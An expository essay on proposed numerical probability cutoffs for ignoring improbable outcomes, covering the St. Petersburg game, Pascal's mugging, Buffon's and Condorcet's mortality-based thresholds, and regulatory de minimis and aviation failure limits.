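# How small is negligible? Proposed numerical cutoffs for ignoring improbable outcomes, and their justifications

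## Why set a probability below which outcomes are ignored

A cutoff is a probability below which a decision rule treats an outcome as if it could not happen. Mathematicians began proposing cutoffs in the early eighteenth century, and philosophers, regulators and engineers have since proposed others. The proposals range from around 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10^150. Many of them respond to a difficulty with the standard theory of rational choice, under which a very improbable outcome can determine what an agent ought to do if the outcome is good or bad enough.

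### Expected utility and the St. Petersburg game

The standard theory starts from utility, a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an option X is the sum, over its possible outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its value to the agent:

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o)

On this theory, a rational agent picks the option with the highest sum. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the example of a lottery with a 50% chance of winning $100, a 20% chance of $200 and a 30% chance of $300. For someone who values each dollar equally, the lottery is worth $50 + $40 + $90 = $180.

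Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, sets out two arguments for maximizing expected utility. The first is that over a long run of gambles, the average gain will very probably be close to the expected utility, so maximizing it is very probably the best policy. The second is a theorem that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms chooses as if maximizing expected utility. Kosonen points out that the long-run argument fails when the prize is so rare that the agent will almost certainly never win it, however long they keep playing, and these are the cases for which people want a cutoff.

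The oldest such case is the St. Petersburg game. A player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and heads on toss k pays 2^k dollars. Heads on the first toss has probability 1/2 and pays $2, which adds $1 to the expected payoff. Each later toss has half the probability and twice the prize of the one before, so it also adds $1, and the expected payoff is infinite. An agent who maximizes expected money should therefore pay any finite fee to play. Yet the player wins $4 or less in three games out of four, and someone who paid $1,000 would lose money in 511 games out of 512.

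The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in 1713 with a die, which Gabriel Cramer replaced with a coin in 1728. Cramer's prizes were 1, 2, 4 and so on, half those above, so in the letters of the time each toss adds 1/2 to the expected prize. Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that a rich player gains less utility than a poor one from the same extra money, which makes the game's expected utility finite. *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that this solution works only for prizes in money. If the first heads on toss k pays 2^k units of utility, the expected utility is infinite again.

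### Pascal's mugging and fanaticism

The same problem arises without an infinite sum. In *Pascal's mugging*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) presents a finite case as a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him tomorrow by magic. Pascal's credence (degree of belief) that the mugger will keep this promise is 1 in 10 quadrillion, or 10^-16. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, so the mugger offers him 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal calculates that he would get an expected 100 happy days in exchange for one, and he hands over the wallet.

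Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, had named the problem two years earlier in *Pascal's Mugging* (2007). He was worried about reasoners who consider a hypothesis less probable if the shortest computer program describing it is longer. A huge number can have a short description. In one notation, 3^^3 stands for 7,625,597,484,987, and adding one more ^ gives a tower of exponents more than seven trillion levels high. The promised reward can therefore grow far faster than the probability shrinks.

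One natural reply is that a bigger promise deserves less belief. Kosonen reports that the philosopher Peter Baumann wants credence in the promise to fall faster than the reward rises, and that the economist Robin Hanson found a reason for such a penalty. If very many people exist, they cannot all control one another's existence, so an agent's credence in having such control should shrink as the number of people grows. Kosonen answers that the mugger can promise to lengthen Pascal's own life instead, and it is less surprising for Pascal to have a special influence over his own future.

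In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that, for any sure good, some tiny probability of a large enough good is better. There is a respectable argument for this view, though it sounds implausible. In a case that Kosonen takes from Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas, someone has one year left to live, and the devil offers to trade it for a 0.999 probability of ten years. He then offers a 0.999^2 probability of a hundred years, and so on, each trade multiplying the years by ten and lowering the probability by a tenth of a percent. Each trade looks like an improvement. After 50,000 of them, the person has given up a certain year for a chance of about 1 in 5 × 10^21 of an unimaginably long life, and almost certainly dies.

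Anyone who rejects fanaticism must either refuse some trade in the series or deny that a chain of improvements ends in something better than it began with. An agent with a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 refuses the 9,206th trade, because the chance of winning first falls below the cutoff there and the agent then gives the prize no weight. Yet the agent accepted the 9,205th trade on almost identical terms. Any sharp cutoff has this problem, and a defender has to explain why the cutoff belongs there and not a few thousand trades earlier or later.

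### Nicolaus Bernoulli's proposal and its main rival

Nicolas Bernoulli, who invented the St. Petersburg game, was also the first to propose ignoring very improbable outcomes as a remedy for it. In a letter of 20 February 1714, published in the *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013), he concluded that the fair value of a gamble is not always its mathematical expectation, because very improbable cases must be "neglected and counted for nulls", however much they might pay. For the same reason, he thought a ticket in an ordinary lottery with one or two very large prizes is worth less than its share of the prize money. The philosopher Bradley Monton later used the name Nicolausian discounting for the procedure of first setting small probabilities to zero and then maximizing expected utility with what remains.

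The 1714 letter gives no numerical cutoff. In 1728, responding to Cramer's rival solution, Bernoulli wrote that one would have to determine how small a probability must be to count as nothing, and that this is impossible because nobody could justify dismissing a chance of 1/100 while keeping one of 1/99. In his example, a sensible man will not pay 20 coins for Cramer's game because he is sure of winning less. The man must then regard every prize of 32 coins or more as impossible, and the probability of winning one of those prizes is 1/32. This cutoff is derived from the price the man will pay, so it cannot also justify that price. Cramer replied that he could find out by consulting himself how much wealth he would care about, but could never fix the point at which a probability becomes zero.

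The main alternative is Cramer's own remedy, bounded utility. He left the probabilities alone and capped the value of the prizes. If no sum above 2^24 coins (about 17 million) pleases him more than 2^24 does, his version of the game is worth 13 coins. Capping all utility, not just the enjoyment of money, also protects Pascal, since no promise can then be worth more than the cap times his credence in it. Bounded utility also has good theoretical support. Karl Menger showed in 1934 that for any unbounded utility function someone can design prizes that bring the paradox back, and the usual axioms of expected utility imply a bound. But the bound must be low enough to help, and with a low bound, further lives or happy days count for almost nothing beyond some point. Kosonen argues that someone who combines a bound with the view that a population's value is the sum of its members' well-being will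 sometimes prefer a prospect that is better for no one and worse for some.

### What a cutoff has to specify besides a number

To apply a rule such as "ignore anything below 1 in a million", an agent must also know which outcomes to group together as one. In the interview *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen illustrates this with the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 30 risk of existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics over the next hundred years. Spread evenly, that is about 1 in 26 million for each hour. An agent who treats each hour's catastrophe as a separate outcome will dismiss them all, and so ignore a 1 in 30 risk.

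The agent also needs to choose a period, or a number of opportunities for the event to occur, such as days, flights or games, over which to calculate the probability. A run of twenty tails at the start of a St. Petersburg game has a probability of about 1 in a million, but over a million games such a run is more likely than not. The same cutoff can therefore lead someone considering a single game to ignore the run, but not a casino considering all the games played there in a year.

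Finally, the cutoff may apply to chances or to credences. The coin's 1 in a million is a chance that anyone can calculate from the set-up, whereas Pascal's 1 in 10 quadrillion is a credence that he more or less made up when the mugger asked. Two people who hear the same promise may have credences that differ by a factor of a thousand, so they may decide differently even if they use the same cutoff.

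### Three claims that writers run together

A person who calls a probability negligible may mean that the event will not happen, that the risk is acceptable, or that the outcome should carry no weight in a decision.

One reason given for ignoring a sufficiently improbable event is that it will not happen. Neugebauer, in *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox*, traces this prediction to Jean d'Alembert and Antoine Augustin Cournot, who held that some events are mathematically possible but physically impossible, such as a heavy cone balancing on its point. Unless it is qualified, the prediction is false, because every shuffle of a pack of cards produces an order that had a probability of about 1 in 8 × 10^67. It can be right only for an event that someone has picked out beforehand.

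Calling a risk acceptable means judging that reducing it is not worth the trouble. Regulators use the term "de minimis" in this sense, for a risk too small to need attention. If 300 million people each face a 1-in-a-million yearly risk of death, about 300 of them will die of it each year. A regulator may accept this risk while still expecting people to die from it.

Nicolausian discounting requires the much stronger claim that very small probabilities should get no weight. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton (2019) advocates discounting such probabilities to zero regardless of the utilities involved. An agent who does so in the simplest way is indifferent between nothing and a free ticket with a one-in-a-quintillion chance of a prize. People can accept a risk without being committed to that indifference, so evidence that they accept some small danger does little to show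 that a rational agent must leave it out of an expected utility calculation.

### The proposals, and what they make the game worth

Most of the older figures below, including those of the naturalist Buffon and the mathematician Émile Borel, come from Neugebauer's survey. Monton's and the mathematician Condorcet's figures come from Kosonen's interview. The smallest number in the table comes from William Dembski, an American advocate of intelligent design, who derived it from a count of the events that could have occurred in the observable universe. The last column gives the value of the St. Petersburg game, with prizes of 2^k, when the agent sets to zero every term whose probability is below the cutoff.

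| Author | Date | Cutoff | Basis | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicolaus Bernoulli | 1728 | 1/32 | Worked example: refusal to pay 20 coins | 5 |
| D'Alembert | 1764 | 1/128 | Unwillingness to stake much on such a chance | 7 |
| Buffon | 1777 | 1/10,000 | Daily risk of death at age 56 | 13 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1762 | 1/100,000 | A more cautious value, in a letter to Buffon | 16 |
| Condorcet | 1785 | 1/144,768 | Risk of death that people disregard | 17 |
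| Borel | 1939 | 10^-6 | Human scale | 19 |
| Borel | 1939 | 10^-15 | Terrestrial scale | 49 |
| Monton | 2019 | 1 in 2 quadrillion | The agent's own choice, within reason | 50 |
| Borel | 1939 | 10^-50 | Cosmic scale | 166 |
| Dembski | from 1998 | 10^-150 | Number of possible events in the universe | 498 |

The price rises slowly as the cutoff falls, because halving the cutoff lets in only one more toss, which adds 1. Dembski's cutoff is smaller than Buffon's by a factor of 10^146, yet it raises the price only from 13 to 498. Common sense about the game is therefore little help in choosing a cutoff. Cramer thought that nobody sensible would pay 20 coins for his version, which corresponds to 40 here. This doesn't rule out the cutoffs from Borel's terrestrial scale downwards, even though they give higher prices, because the diminishing value of money would bring those prices down as well.

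The position of the cutoff matters a great deal in the mugger's case, because he chooses how large a reward to promise. If Pascal adopts Monton's cutoff of 1 in 2 quadrillion, he keeps his wallet, because he puts the probability that the mugger will deliver at 1 in 10 quadrillion. But he also puts the probability that the mugger has magic powers at 1 in a quadrillion. If he had given that figure for the whole promise, it would have been above the cutoff, and any reward of more than a quadrillion happy days would have made handing over the wallet the better choice. Under Buffon's cutoff, a mugger whom Pascal gave a 1 in 5,000 chance of delivering could still get the wallet by promising a little over 5,000 happy days.

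## Daily risk of death as the yardstick: Buffon, Bernoulli and Condorcet

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon based his cutoff on a danger that he thought sensible people already disregard, death within the next 24 hours. He looked up its probability and arrived at 1 in 10,000. He thought this method justified his choice of number, whereas Nicolaus Bernoulli thought that nobody could justify one cutoff over another close to it.

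Buffon published the argument in an essay on "moral arithmetic", part of a 1777 supplement to his *Natural History*. According to Ducel's *Introduction à la pensée mathématique de Buffon*, he was already writing to Gabriel Cramer about the St. Petersburg game in 1731, and by 1762 he had told Daniel Bernoulli how he found a cutoff.

### From the mortality tables to 1 in 10,000

Buffon's essay, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon’s ‘Essays on Moral Arithmetic’* (2010), starts from the strongest certainty that experience can give. Taking the world to be 6,000 years old, he reckoned that the sun had risen about 2,190,000 times. He doubled the odds of another sunrise with each sunrise after the first, which gives odds of 2^2,189,999 to 1, a number about 660,000 digits long. People need far less certainty than that to act. They need only what eighteenth-century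 writers called moral certainty, a probability high enough to treat as certain in practice, and Buffon wanted to know how high it had to be.

Buffon reasoned that nothing affects people more than the fear of death, so a probability too low to make someone fear death should not make them fear anything else. A healthy man of 56, with mature judgment and long experience, does not fear dying in the next 24 hours. Yet the mortality tables give odds of only 10,189 to 1 that he will survive the day, or a 1 in 10,190 probability of death. Buffon concluded that any equal or smaller probability "must be regarded as zero". He applied the same cutoff to hopes, because he thought that hope differs from fear only in sign and that no hope is as intense as the fear of death. He then rounded the figure to 1 in 10,000.

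Buffon also used 10,000 as the threshold for when an observed regularity counts as established. If something with an unknown but constant cause happens thirteen times in a row, he put the odds that it will happen again at 8,192 to 1. After fourteen times they are 16,384 to 1, so he considered a discovery in physics morally certain after thirteen or fourteen successful trials. Doubling the odds with each repetition is a generous assumption. Someone would get roughly the same odds by starting with the belief that the thing is equally likely to happen always or to happen at random half the time. Buffon excluded games of chance, where a card that has won three times is no more likely to win a fourth.

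The cutoff was only part of Buffon's answer to the St. Petersburg game. With Cramer's smaller prizes, which Buffon counted in écus, a cutoff of 1 in 10,000 leaves thirteen tosses, with an expected value of 6.5 écus. As Hey and colleagues explain, he also argued that very large prizes add little to a person's well-being. He had a child play 2,048 games, which paid 4.91 écus on average. This experiment cannot support the cutoff, because the longest game took nine tosses, and the games Buffon proposed to ignore, those of fourteen tosses or more, occur only once in 8,192 games on average.

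### The versions of Diderot and Daniel Bernoulli

The encyclopedist Denis Diderot credited Buffon with the idea and used it to decide when people may presume that a missing man is dead. *Absent (Calculus of probabilities)* describes ten thousand men of the same age and health, one of whom is certain to die today. If that group is too small to free each man entirely from the fear of death, Diderot doubles it to twenty thousand. People may then presume a missing man dead once only one in twenty thousand men like him would still be alive, by which time he would be extremely old.

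Diderot allowed cutoffs other than Buffon's 1 in 10,000. Anyone still uneasy at that risk can take a larger group, so the cutoff depends on how easily people are frightened. In his example, one of the men is certain to die, but each ignores the chance that he will be the one.

Daniel Bernoulli wrote to Buffon on 19 March 1762. He approved of the method but pointed out that people who are ill do fear death, so only the healthy have the calm that Buffon relied on. Because a healthy man's risk must be lower than the average, Bernoulli thought the principle led to a cutoff of 1 in 100,000. Buffon conceded in a footnote that the odds for a healthy man might be a little better than 10,000 to 1, but he saw hardly any need to raise them to 100,000 to 1 and added that doing so would not affect his main conclusions.

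Bernoulli had the stronger argument. Buffon's premise was about a man in good health, so he needed the probability that a healthy man dies within a day. Bernoulli's figure implies that about nine in ten of the men who die on a given day were already ill that morning, and the true share may well be higher. The choice of cutoff also matters more than Buffon allowed. Bernoulli's adds only three tosses to the St. Petersburg game, but a ticket in a 50,000-ticket lottery keeps its full value under his cutoff and is worth nothing under Buffon's.

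### Whether a man without fear is ignoring the risk

Correcting the table this way does not fix the argument's main weakness. A man of 56 can do almost nothing about the chance that he will die today, so he would gain nothing by worrying about it, and his calm is weak evidence that he gives the risk no weight. A choice would be better evidence. Suppose someone offers him a penny to swallow a pill that kills one person in 10,190. If he gives that probability no weight, he should accept. I doubt many people would, and those who refuse are giving weight to a risk exactly as large as the one they calmly run every day.

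The debate over smallpox inoculation is a real case of this kind. In *On the Duration of Life* (1768), d'Alembert put the risk of dying from inoculation at about 1 in 300, incurred within a month. Buffon's man of 56 has about a 1 in 335 chance of dying in any month. D'Alembert nevertheless thought the usual calculations gave the risk of inoculation too little weight, because it falls within so short a time. He imagined a lottery in which half the players die at once and the rest live another hundred years. Players would live fifty more years on average, which is more than people can ordinarily expect, yet d'Alembert could not imagine anyone wanting to enter. He explained that the ordinary risk of dying is spread thinly over a long time. The risk of inoculation also differs from the ordinary risk in being voluntary.

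Buffon discussed a similar objection. If a friend leaves a large sum of money with us, we write a note recording it the same day. A man who loves someone would reproach himself for delaying by a day the arrangements to secure that person's happiness. In both cases people act as if sudden death were a real possibility. Buffon answered that we often do more for others than for ourselves, and that we write the note out of honesty and for the owner's peace of mind, without fearing that we will die in the next 24 hours.

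This may well be true of our motives, but it does not explain why the owner should want the note. One reason is that the person holding the money might die. If a deposit of 10,000 livres would be lost without a record, waiting until tomorrow costs the owner about one livre on average, which justifies a minute of writing. The example is not decisive, because a note also guards against forgetfulness and dishonesty, which are more likely than sudden death. But if every sensible person should treat a day's risk of death as zero, that risk would be no reason at all to write the note today.

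Buffon also considered the objection that hope seems to arise at lower probabilities than fear, so one cannot be used to measure the other. He replied that he was measuring the reasons for these feelings, and that a wise man considers only the probability. This reply undermines his starting point, because he had based the cutoff on a feeling, the calm of a 56-year-old man. If feelings can be out of proportion to probabilities, that calm may be as mistaken as the lottery player's hope, which Buffon dismisses.

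Even if people are right not to worry about their daily risk of death, this justifies ignoring other equally improbable outcomes only if those outcomes matter no more than one's own death. Many parents would consider the death of their children worse. Someone who values happy days in proportion to their number cannot dismiss Pascal's mugger on the ground that nothing moves people more than the fear of dying. Buffon was thinking mainly of money prizes, and it is much more plausible that these matter no more than one's own death.

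### Adding up the days

A daily risk of 1 in 10,190 comes to about 3.5% over a year. Even if the risk did not rise with age, a man of 56 would be slightly more likely than not to die within twenty years. If he treats each day's risk as zero, he never has a reason to make his will today rather than tomorrow, and he may put it off until he dies.

A defender of Buffon could borrow d'Alembert's explanation that a risk spread over many days deserves less weight than the same risk run all at once. But d'Alembert claimed only that it deserves less weight, not that it deserves none. He also admitted that people can only offer hypotheses about how much the length of time should matter.

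The same problem affects the example Buffon hoped would make his cutoff convincing. A man insists on buying a ticket every day in a lottery with one prize and ten thousand blanks. Buffon says that the man's hope of winning is zero, and that one could cure him of it by betting him, at even odds, that he will die before he wins.

If the player is 56 and his daily risk of death never changes, he has a 1 in 10,001 chance of winning each day and a 1 in 10,190 chance of dying. The probability that the win comes first is

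(1/10,001) / (1/10,001 + 1/10,190) ≈ 0.505

so Buffon would be making a very slightly bad bet. What saves him is that people become more likely to die as they age, while the player needs about nineteen years of daily tickets to have an even chance of the prize. If the death rate doubles with every nine years of age, a player who starts at 56 dies first about two times in three. Against a young man, whose risk of death stays low for decades, Buffon would probably lose.

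Buffon's offer of even odds is also strangely cautious for someone who considers the player's hope to be zero. If no ticket had any chance, he could safely offer a thousand to one. The player who starts at 56 has about one chance in three of collecting the prize, which someone who ignores each ticket separately will miss. The player may still be foolish, because lotteries usually charge more for a ticket than its share of the prize money, but that is an ordinary expected-value argument and doesn't depend on a cutoff.

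### Condorcet and the boat to Calais

In a 1785 book on the use of probability in collective decisions, Condorcet sought a number for how sure a citizen should be that a court will not convict him of a crime he did not commit. As Daston explains in *Condorcet and the Meaning of Enlightenment* (2007), he wanted to compare false conviction with a risk so small that anyone would take it without a second thought. His example was crossing from Dover to Calais in calm weather, on a seaworthy packet boat with a competent crew.

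Condorcet had no reliable statistics for the crossing, so he turned to mortality tables. He used the difference between the risks of dying within the next week at two ages close together. The difference was 1 in 144,768, which corresponds to a probability of about 0.999993 that a citizen will escape false conviction. The denominator is 52 times 2,784, which suggests that he divided a yearly difference of 1 in 2,784 by the number of weeks in a year.

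In *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen describes Condorcet's justification as similar to Buffon's. Both men relied on mortality tables, but Condorcet at least tried to avoid the main weakness in Buffon's argument, which is that people plainly neglect the daily risk of death only because they are used to it and cannot escape it. According to Daston, Condorcet insisted that people must take the risk voluntarily and knowingly, and he excluded risks that they neglect only because these are "habitual and inevitable".

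Condorcet's replacement may not meet his own condition. Nobody chooses to be 40 instead of 39, and a man who feels no more anxious after his birthday may not have noticed that his risk has risen. The boat is a better example because the passengers choose to board it, but they do so to reach Calais. A passenger who would not take the same risk for nothing gives it some weight, and has decided that the journey is worth more. The example therefore supports calling the risk acceptable, which was enough for Condorcet's purpose of finding an acceptable risk for a system of justice, but it does not justify leaving the risk out of the calculation altogether.

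Condorcet also assumed that someone untroubled by one small risk will be equally untroubled by any other of the same size. Daston objects that psychologists have found otherwise, for example in people's preference for cars over aeroplanes. Buffon needs the same assumption because he extends his argument from the fear of death to every other fear and hope.

The two figures also cover different periods, a week for Condorcet's and a day for Buffon's, so comparing them directly makes them look closer than they are. The table converts each figure to a common period, assuming the risk is constant.

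| Author | Figure given | Period | Equivalent per day | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buffon | 1 in 10,190 | Day | 1 in 10,190 | About 1 in 28 |
| Daniel Bernoulli | 1 in 100,000 | Day | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 274 |
| Condorcet | 1 in 144,768 | Week | About 1 in 1,013,000 | About 1 in 2,784 |

Condorcet's number is about fourteen times smaller than Buffon's, but it is a weekly risk, so per day it is about a hundred times smaller. A weekly risk is also hard to apply to the courts. If a citizen ran a 1 in 144,768 risk of false conviction every week for fifty years, he would have about a 1 in 56 chance of being falsely convicted. The risk would be as small as Condorcet intended if he ran it once in his life. Mortality tables can't be used to decide whether a just society should guarantee the weekly limit or the lifetime one.

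### A cutoff that moves with public health

Buffon's number also depends on the time and place his mortality tables come from. It corresponds to a yearly death rate of about 3.5% at the age of 56, and in rich countries today the rate at that age is several times lower. If a man of 56 has a 1% chance of dying within the year, his daily risk is about 1 in 36,500, and at 0.5% it is about 1 in 73,000. With these risks as cutoffs, the value of the St. Petersburg game with prizes of 2^k would rise from 13 to 15 or 16. Bernoulli's correction for the sick would lower the cutoffs by perhaps another factor of ten.

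A change of this size would not trouble someone who only wanted a rough figure, but it is harder to accept in a principle of rational choice. On Buffon's argument, a ticket in his lottery was worth nothing in 1777 but would now be worth its full share of the prize, because doctors and engineers have made middle age safer, even though the lottery itself has not changed.

The choice of age raises the same problem within a single table. Buffon picked 56 because he thought a man's reason and experience were then at their height. But a man of 30, whose risk is much lower, may be just as calm about the next 24 hours, and so may a healthy man of 70, whose risk is higher. If calm shows that a probability counts as zero, Buffon should have looked for the oldest person who is still unafraid, and his cutoff would have been larger. Calm varies far less with age than the risk of death does, so it is a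 poor measure of that risk.

A nineteenth-century treatise on probability, printed in *On the value of annuities and reversionary payments, with numerous tables*, dismisses Buffon's and Condorcet's attempts to set a cutoff with the words "it is obvious that this fraction is arbitrary". It offers little argument beyond the remark that Condorcet used a different method and "of course" obtained a very different result. That disagreement alone would not prove the cutoffs arbitrary, since one of the two men might have been right. The stronger grounds are that neither showed why a person untroubled by a risk must be giving it no weight, and that each could have reached another number by choosing a different age or period.

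The economist Reinhard Selten, whom Hey and colleagues quote, similarly argued in 1998 that there is usually no good theoretical reason to specify a very small probability as 10^-5 rather than 10^-10. He also rejected the idea that describing something extremely improbable as impossible is an "unforgivable sin". His tolerance is reasonable where the stakes are modest, as they were in most of Buffon's examples.

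The nineteenth-century treatise does suggest a use for such numbers: each man might find out what risk his own temperament allows him to disregard, and compare it with calculated probabilities that mean little to him in the abstract. Someone who hears that a danger has a probability of 1 in 50,000 may find it helpful to know that this is about a fifth of the risk that Buffon's man of 56 ran every day. Regulators make similar comparisons with background risks. To decide whether the danger is worth acting on, a person still needs to know what he stands to lose and what he would have to give up to avoid it.

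## Risk levels that regulators and safety engineers treat as too small to act on

Regulators have to decide what risk is acceptable for everyone who eats a food, lives near a reactor or boards an aircraft, rather than leaving each person to choose. Many therefore set a de minimis level, below which they treat a risk as too small to act on. The term comes from a legal maxim that the law does not concern itself with trifles. According to the University of Delaware's *Concept of a De Minimis Risk*, US agencies often set the level at a 1 in a million increase in the risk of harm over a 70-year lifetime.

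### Where one in a million came from

The toxicologist Kathryn Kelly tried to find out why agencies used one in a million as a cutoff for acceptable risk in *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (1991). None of the officials she reached at these agencies knew the basis for the number, and someone at a federal agency told her, "You really shouldn't be asking these questions".

Just before Thanksgiving in 1959, the weedkiller aminotriazole turned up in cranberries, and the US health department asked the National Cancer Institute which carcinogens were safe, and in what amounts. Mantel and Bryan (1961), in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents*, proposed that a dose is virtually safe if it gives a person no more than a 1 in 100 million risk of cancer.

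No experiment can measure a risk of 1 in 100 million, because it would take hundreds of millions of animals. Mantel and Bryan therefore extrapolated down from results at high doses. If 100 rats receive a dose and none develops a tumour, the true risk at that dose is below about 4.5%, with 99% confidence. Mantel and Bryan assumed that the risk then falls along the tail of a normal curve, moving out by one standard deviation for every tenfold cut in the dose. Under that assumption, the dose with a 1 in 100 million risk is about 8,000 times smaller than the one the rats received. They admitted that their inputs, including the target of 1 in 100 million, were arbitrary.

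The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took up the procedure in 1973 for drug residues in meat. A 1958 law, the Delaney Clause, banned food additives that cause cancer in people or animals. Congress later let farmers give livestock carcinogenic drugs such as DES, a synthetic hormone, provided that inspectors found no residue in the meat. As laboratories learned to detect ever smaller traces, the FDA had to decide how sensitive the inspectors' test should be. According to *The DES "Sensitivity of the Method" Rulemakings*, the FDA proposed that the test must detect any residue with a risk above 1 in 100 million, and it too called the level arbitrary. By 1977 the FDA had settled on 1 in a million. In Rodricks's 2019 account, the FDA's Peter Barton Hutt made the change "after extensive discussions".

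The hundredfold increase in permitted risk raises the permitted residue only about sevenfold on Mantel and Bryan's curve. If risk rises in proportion to dose, as US regulators now usually assume for carcinogens, the permitted residue also rises a hundredfold.

Kelly concludes that one in a million has "no scientific or regulatory basis". She is right that nobody derived the number, but this hardly matters for the FDA's original purpose. Econlib's *Risk and Safety* explains that the agency wanted a number essentially equivalent to zero, and 1 in 2 million would have served just as well. It also notes that everyone has about a 1 in a million chance of dying in any given hour. The lack of a derivation matters more when other agencies use the same number to decide how much companies must spend on cleaning up land.

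### How other agencies set their levels

The Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) 1990 rules for abandoned waste sites treat an extra lifetime cancer risk of between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million as generally acceptable, and make 1 in a million the starting point for cleanup goals. According to Matthew Adler's *Why De Minimis?* (2007), the EPA does not require a cleanup if the risk is below 1 in a million for a person with the highest exposure that is reasonably likely. Congress used the same number in the Clean Air Act, which requires the EPA to consider stricter limits if an industry's emissions of a carcinogen give the most exposed person a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in a million. The lower end of the EPA's range for waste sites is the FDA's convention, the upper end leaves room for practical difficulties, and neither comes from a calculation.

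Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regards a 1 in a million risk of death per year as "broadly acceptable". In guidance from 2001, it compared this with a background risk of death of about 1 in 100 a year, averaged over a lifetime, and with the risks that people accept from gas, electricity and air travel. The comparison would also make 1 in 500,000 look reasonable, so this level is a convention too. It is about seventy times looser than the FDA's level, because the FDA's one in a million is a lifetime risk.

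Some authorities allow larger risks when they expect a larger benefit. A US Army manual, quoted in *Military / radiation "acceptable risk" numbers*, allows deployed soldiers a cancer risk of 1 in 10,000 on grounds of military necessity. This is a hundred times the level for food additives.

### Two court cases

American courts have considered whether the law allows, or even requires, agencies to ignore small risks. In the Benzene case of 1980, the Supreme Court struck down a new limit on benzene in workplace air because the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had lowered it from 10 parts per million to 1 without first finding that workers faced a significant risk at the old level. In the main opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens wrote that a 1 in a billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water clearly could not be significant. But if regularly breathing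 petrol vapour containing 2% benzene carried a 1 in 1,000 chance of death, he wrote, a reasonable person might well consider that risk significant.

Stevens's two examples are a factor of a million apart, and he left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant. Adler reports that OSHA does not regulate a carcinogen if the risk to someone exposed for a whole working life is substantially below 1 in 1,000, the larger of Stevens's two figures. Stevens gave that figure as an example of a risk worth acting on, but he did not say it was the minimum.

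In *Public Citizen v. Young* (1987), a federal appeals court considered two dyes for cosmetics and medicines that had caused cancer in laboratory animals. The FDA estimated the lifetime risk to a user at no more than 1 in 9 million for Red No. 19 and 1 in 19 billion for Orange No. 17. If all 340 million Americans used the orange dye throughout their lives, the chance of a single case of cancer would be about 2%. The judges agreed that the risks were trivial but refused to allow an exception, because Congress had banned any colour additive that causes cancer in animals and had left the agency no discretion.

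The judges were interpreting a statute, so their decision isn't evidence that a risk of 1 in 19 billion is worth worrying about. But the decision still has practical effects. In January 2025 the FDA applied the Delaney Clause to another dye, Red No. 3, which causes cancer in male rats through a mechanism that the agency says does not occur in humans.

### The nuclear safety goals

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) based its level on existing risks. Under goals it adopted in 1986, reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of prompt accidental death that an average person living near a plant already faces. Adler puts this limit at 1 in 2 million a year, which implies a background risk of 1 in 2,000. The NRC set the same percentage for cancer deaths. Cancer kills roughly 1 in 550 Americans each year, so the cancer limit is about 1 in 550,000 a year.

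In *SECY-89-102*, the NRC's secretary, Samuel Chilk (1990), explained that the commission wanted to define a level of safety it considered "safe enough". The commission's safety goals are a non-binding policy statement, but NRC staff drew on them to write the guidelines they use when deciding whether to require changes to existing plants.

The commission derived this limit with arithmetic anyone can repeat, but it still had to choose the 0.1%. A risk a thousand times smaller than the ones people already run is easy to defend for a single industry, but if a thousand industries each added that much, everyone's risk of a fatal accident would double. Like Buffon's level, the limit also changes with the background risk. If more people died in other accidents, such as drug overdoses, the goal would permit more deaths from reactors.

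### One in a billion per flight hour

Aviation engineers have a more detailed calculation. The Joint Aviation Authorities (JAA), a European body that set common standards for aircraft, gave it in *System Design and Analysis*. Serious accidents from operational and airframe causes had happened about once in every million flight hours, and failures in the aircraft's systems had caused about a tenth of them. The JAA thought that new designs should do no worse, so it allowed them one such accident in ten million hours. It then divided this allowance among about 100 failure conditions, each of which could prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely:

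10^-6 × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10^-9 per flight hour

This is an example of a probability budget, a total risk that a designer divides among the events that could cause the harm. The last step is the weakest. The JAA wrote that it had assumed the number 100 "arbitrarily", because otherwise nobody could tell whether a design met the target until engineers had analysed all its systems together. An aircraft with 1,000 such failure conditions, each exactly at the limit, would have an accident every million hours, ten times the intended rate. The International Federation of Airworthiness reports that the European Union's aviation agency plans to apply the same limit to electric air taxis carrying passengers over congested areas.

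In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) established its system safety criteria in 1970. It revised them in *System Safety Assessments* (2024), partly to deal with hidden failures that become dangerous when a second failure occurs. The regulation requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable", and the FAA gives the numbers in separate, non-binding guidance, also called *System Design and Analysis* (2024). These are the approximate limits for each failure condition:

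| Severity | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a small number of people | 10^-7 |
| Major | Physical distress, possibly with injuries | 10^-5 |
| Minor | Discomfort, or slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 |

Each step up in severity lowers the limit by a factor of a hundred, so the engineers take the stakes into account. The FAA generally considers a calculation insufficient by itself because the analysis is too uncertain. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, and with rare exceptions it will not accept a claim that a single failure is extremely improbable. The JAA similarly warned that a long record without a particular failure "can never be enough".

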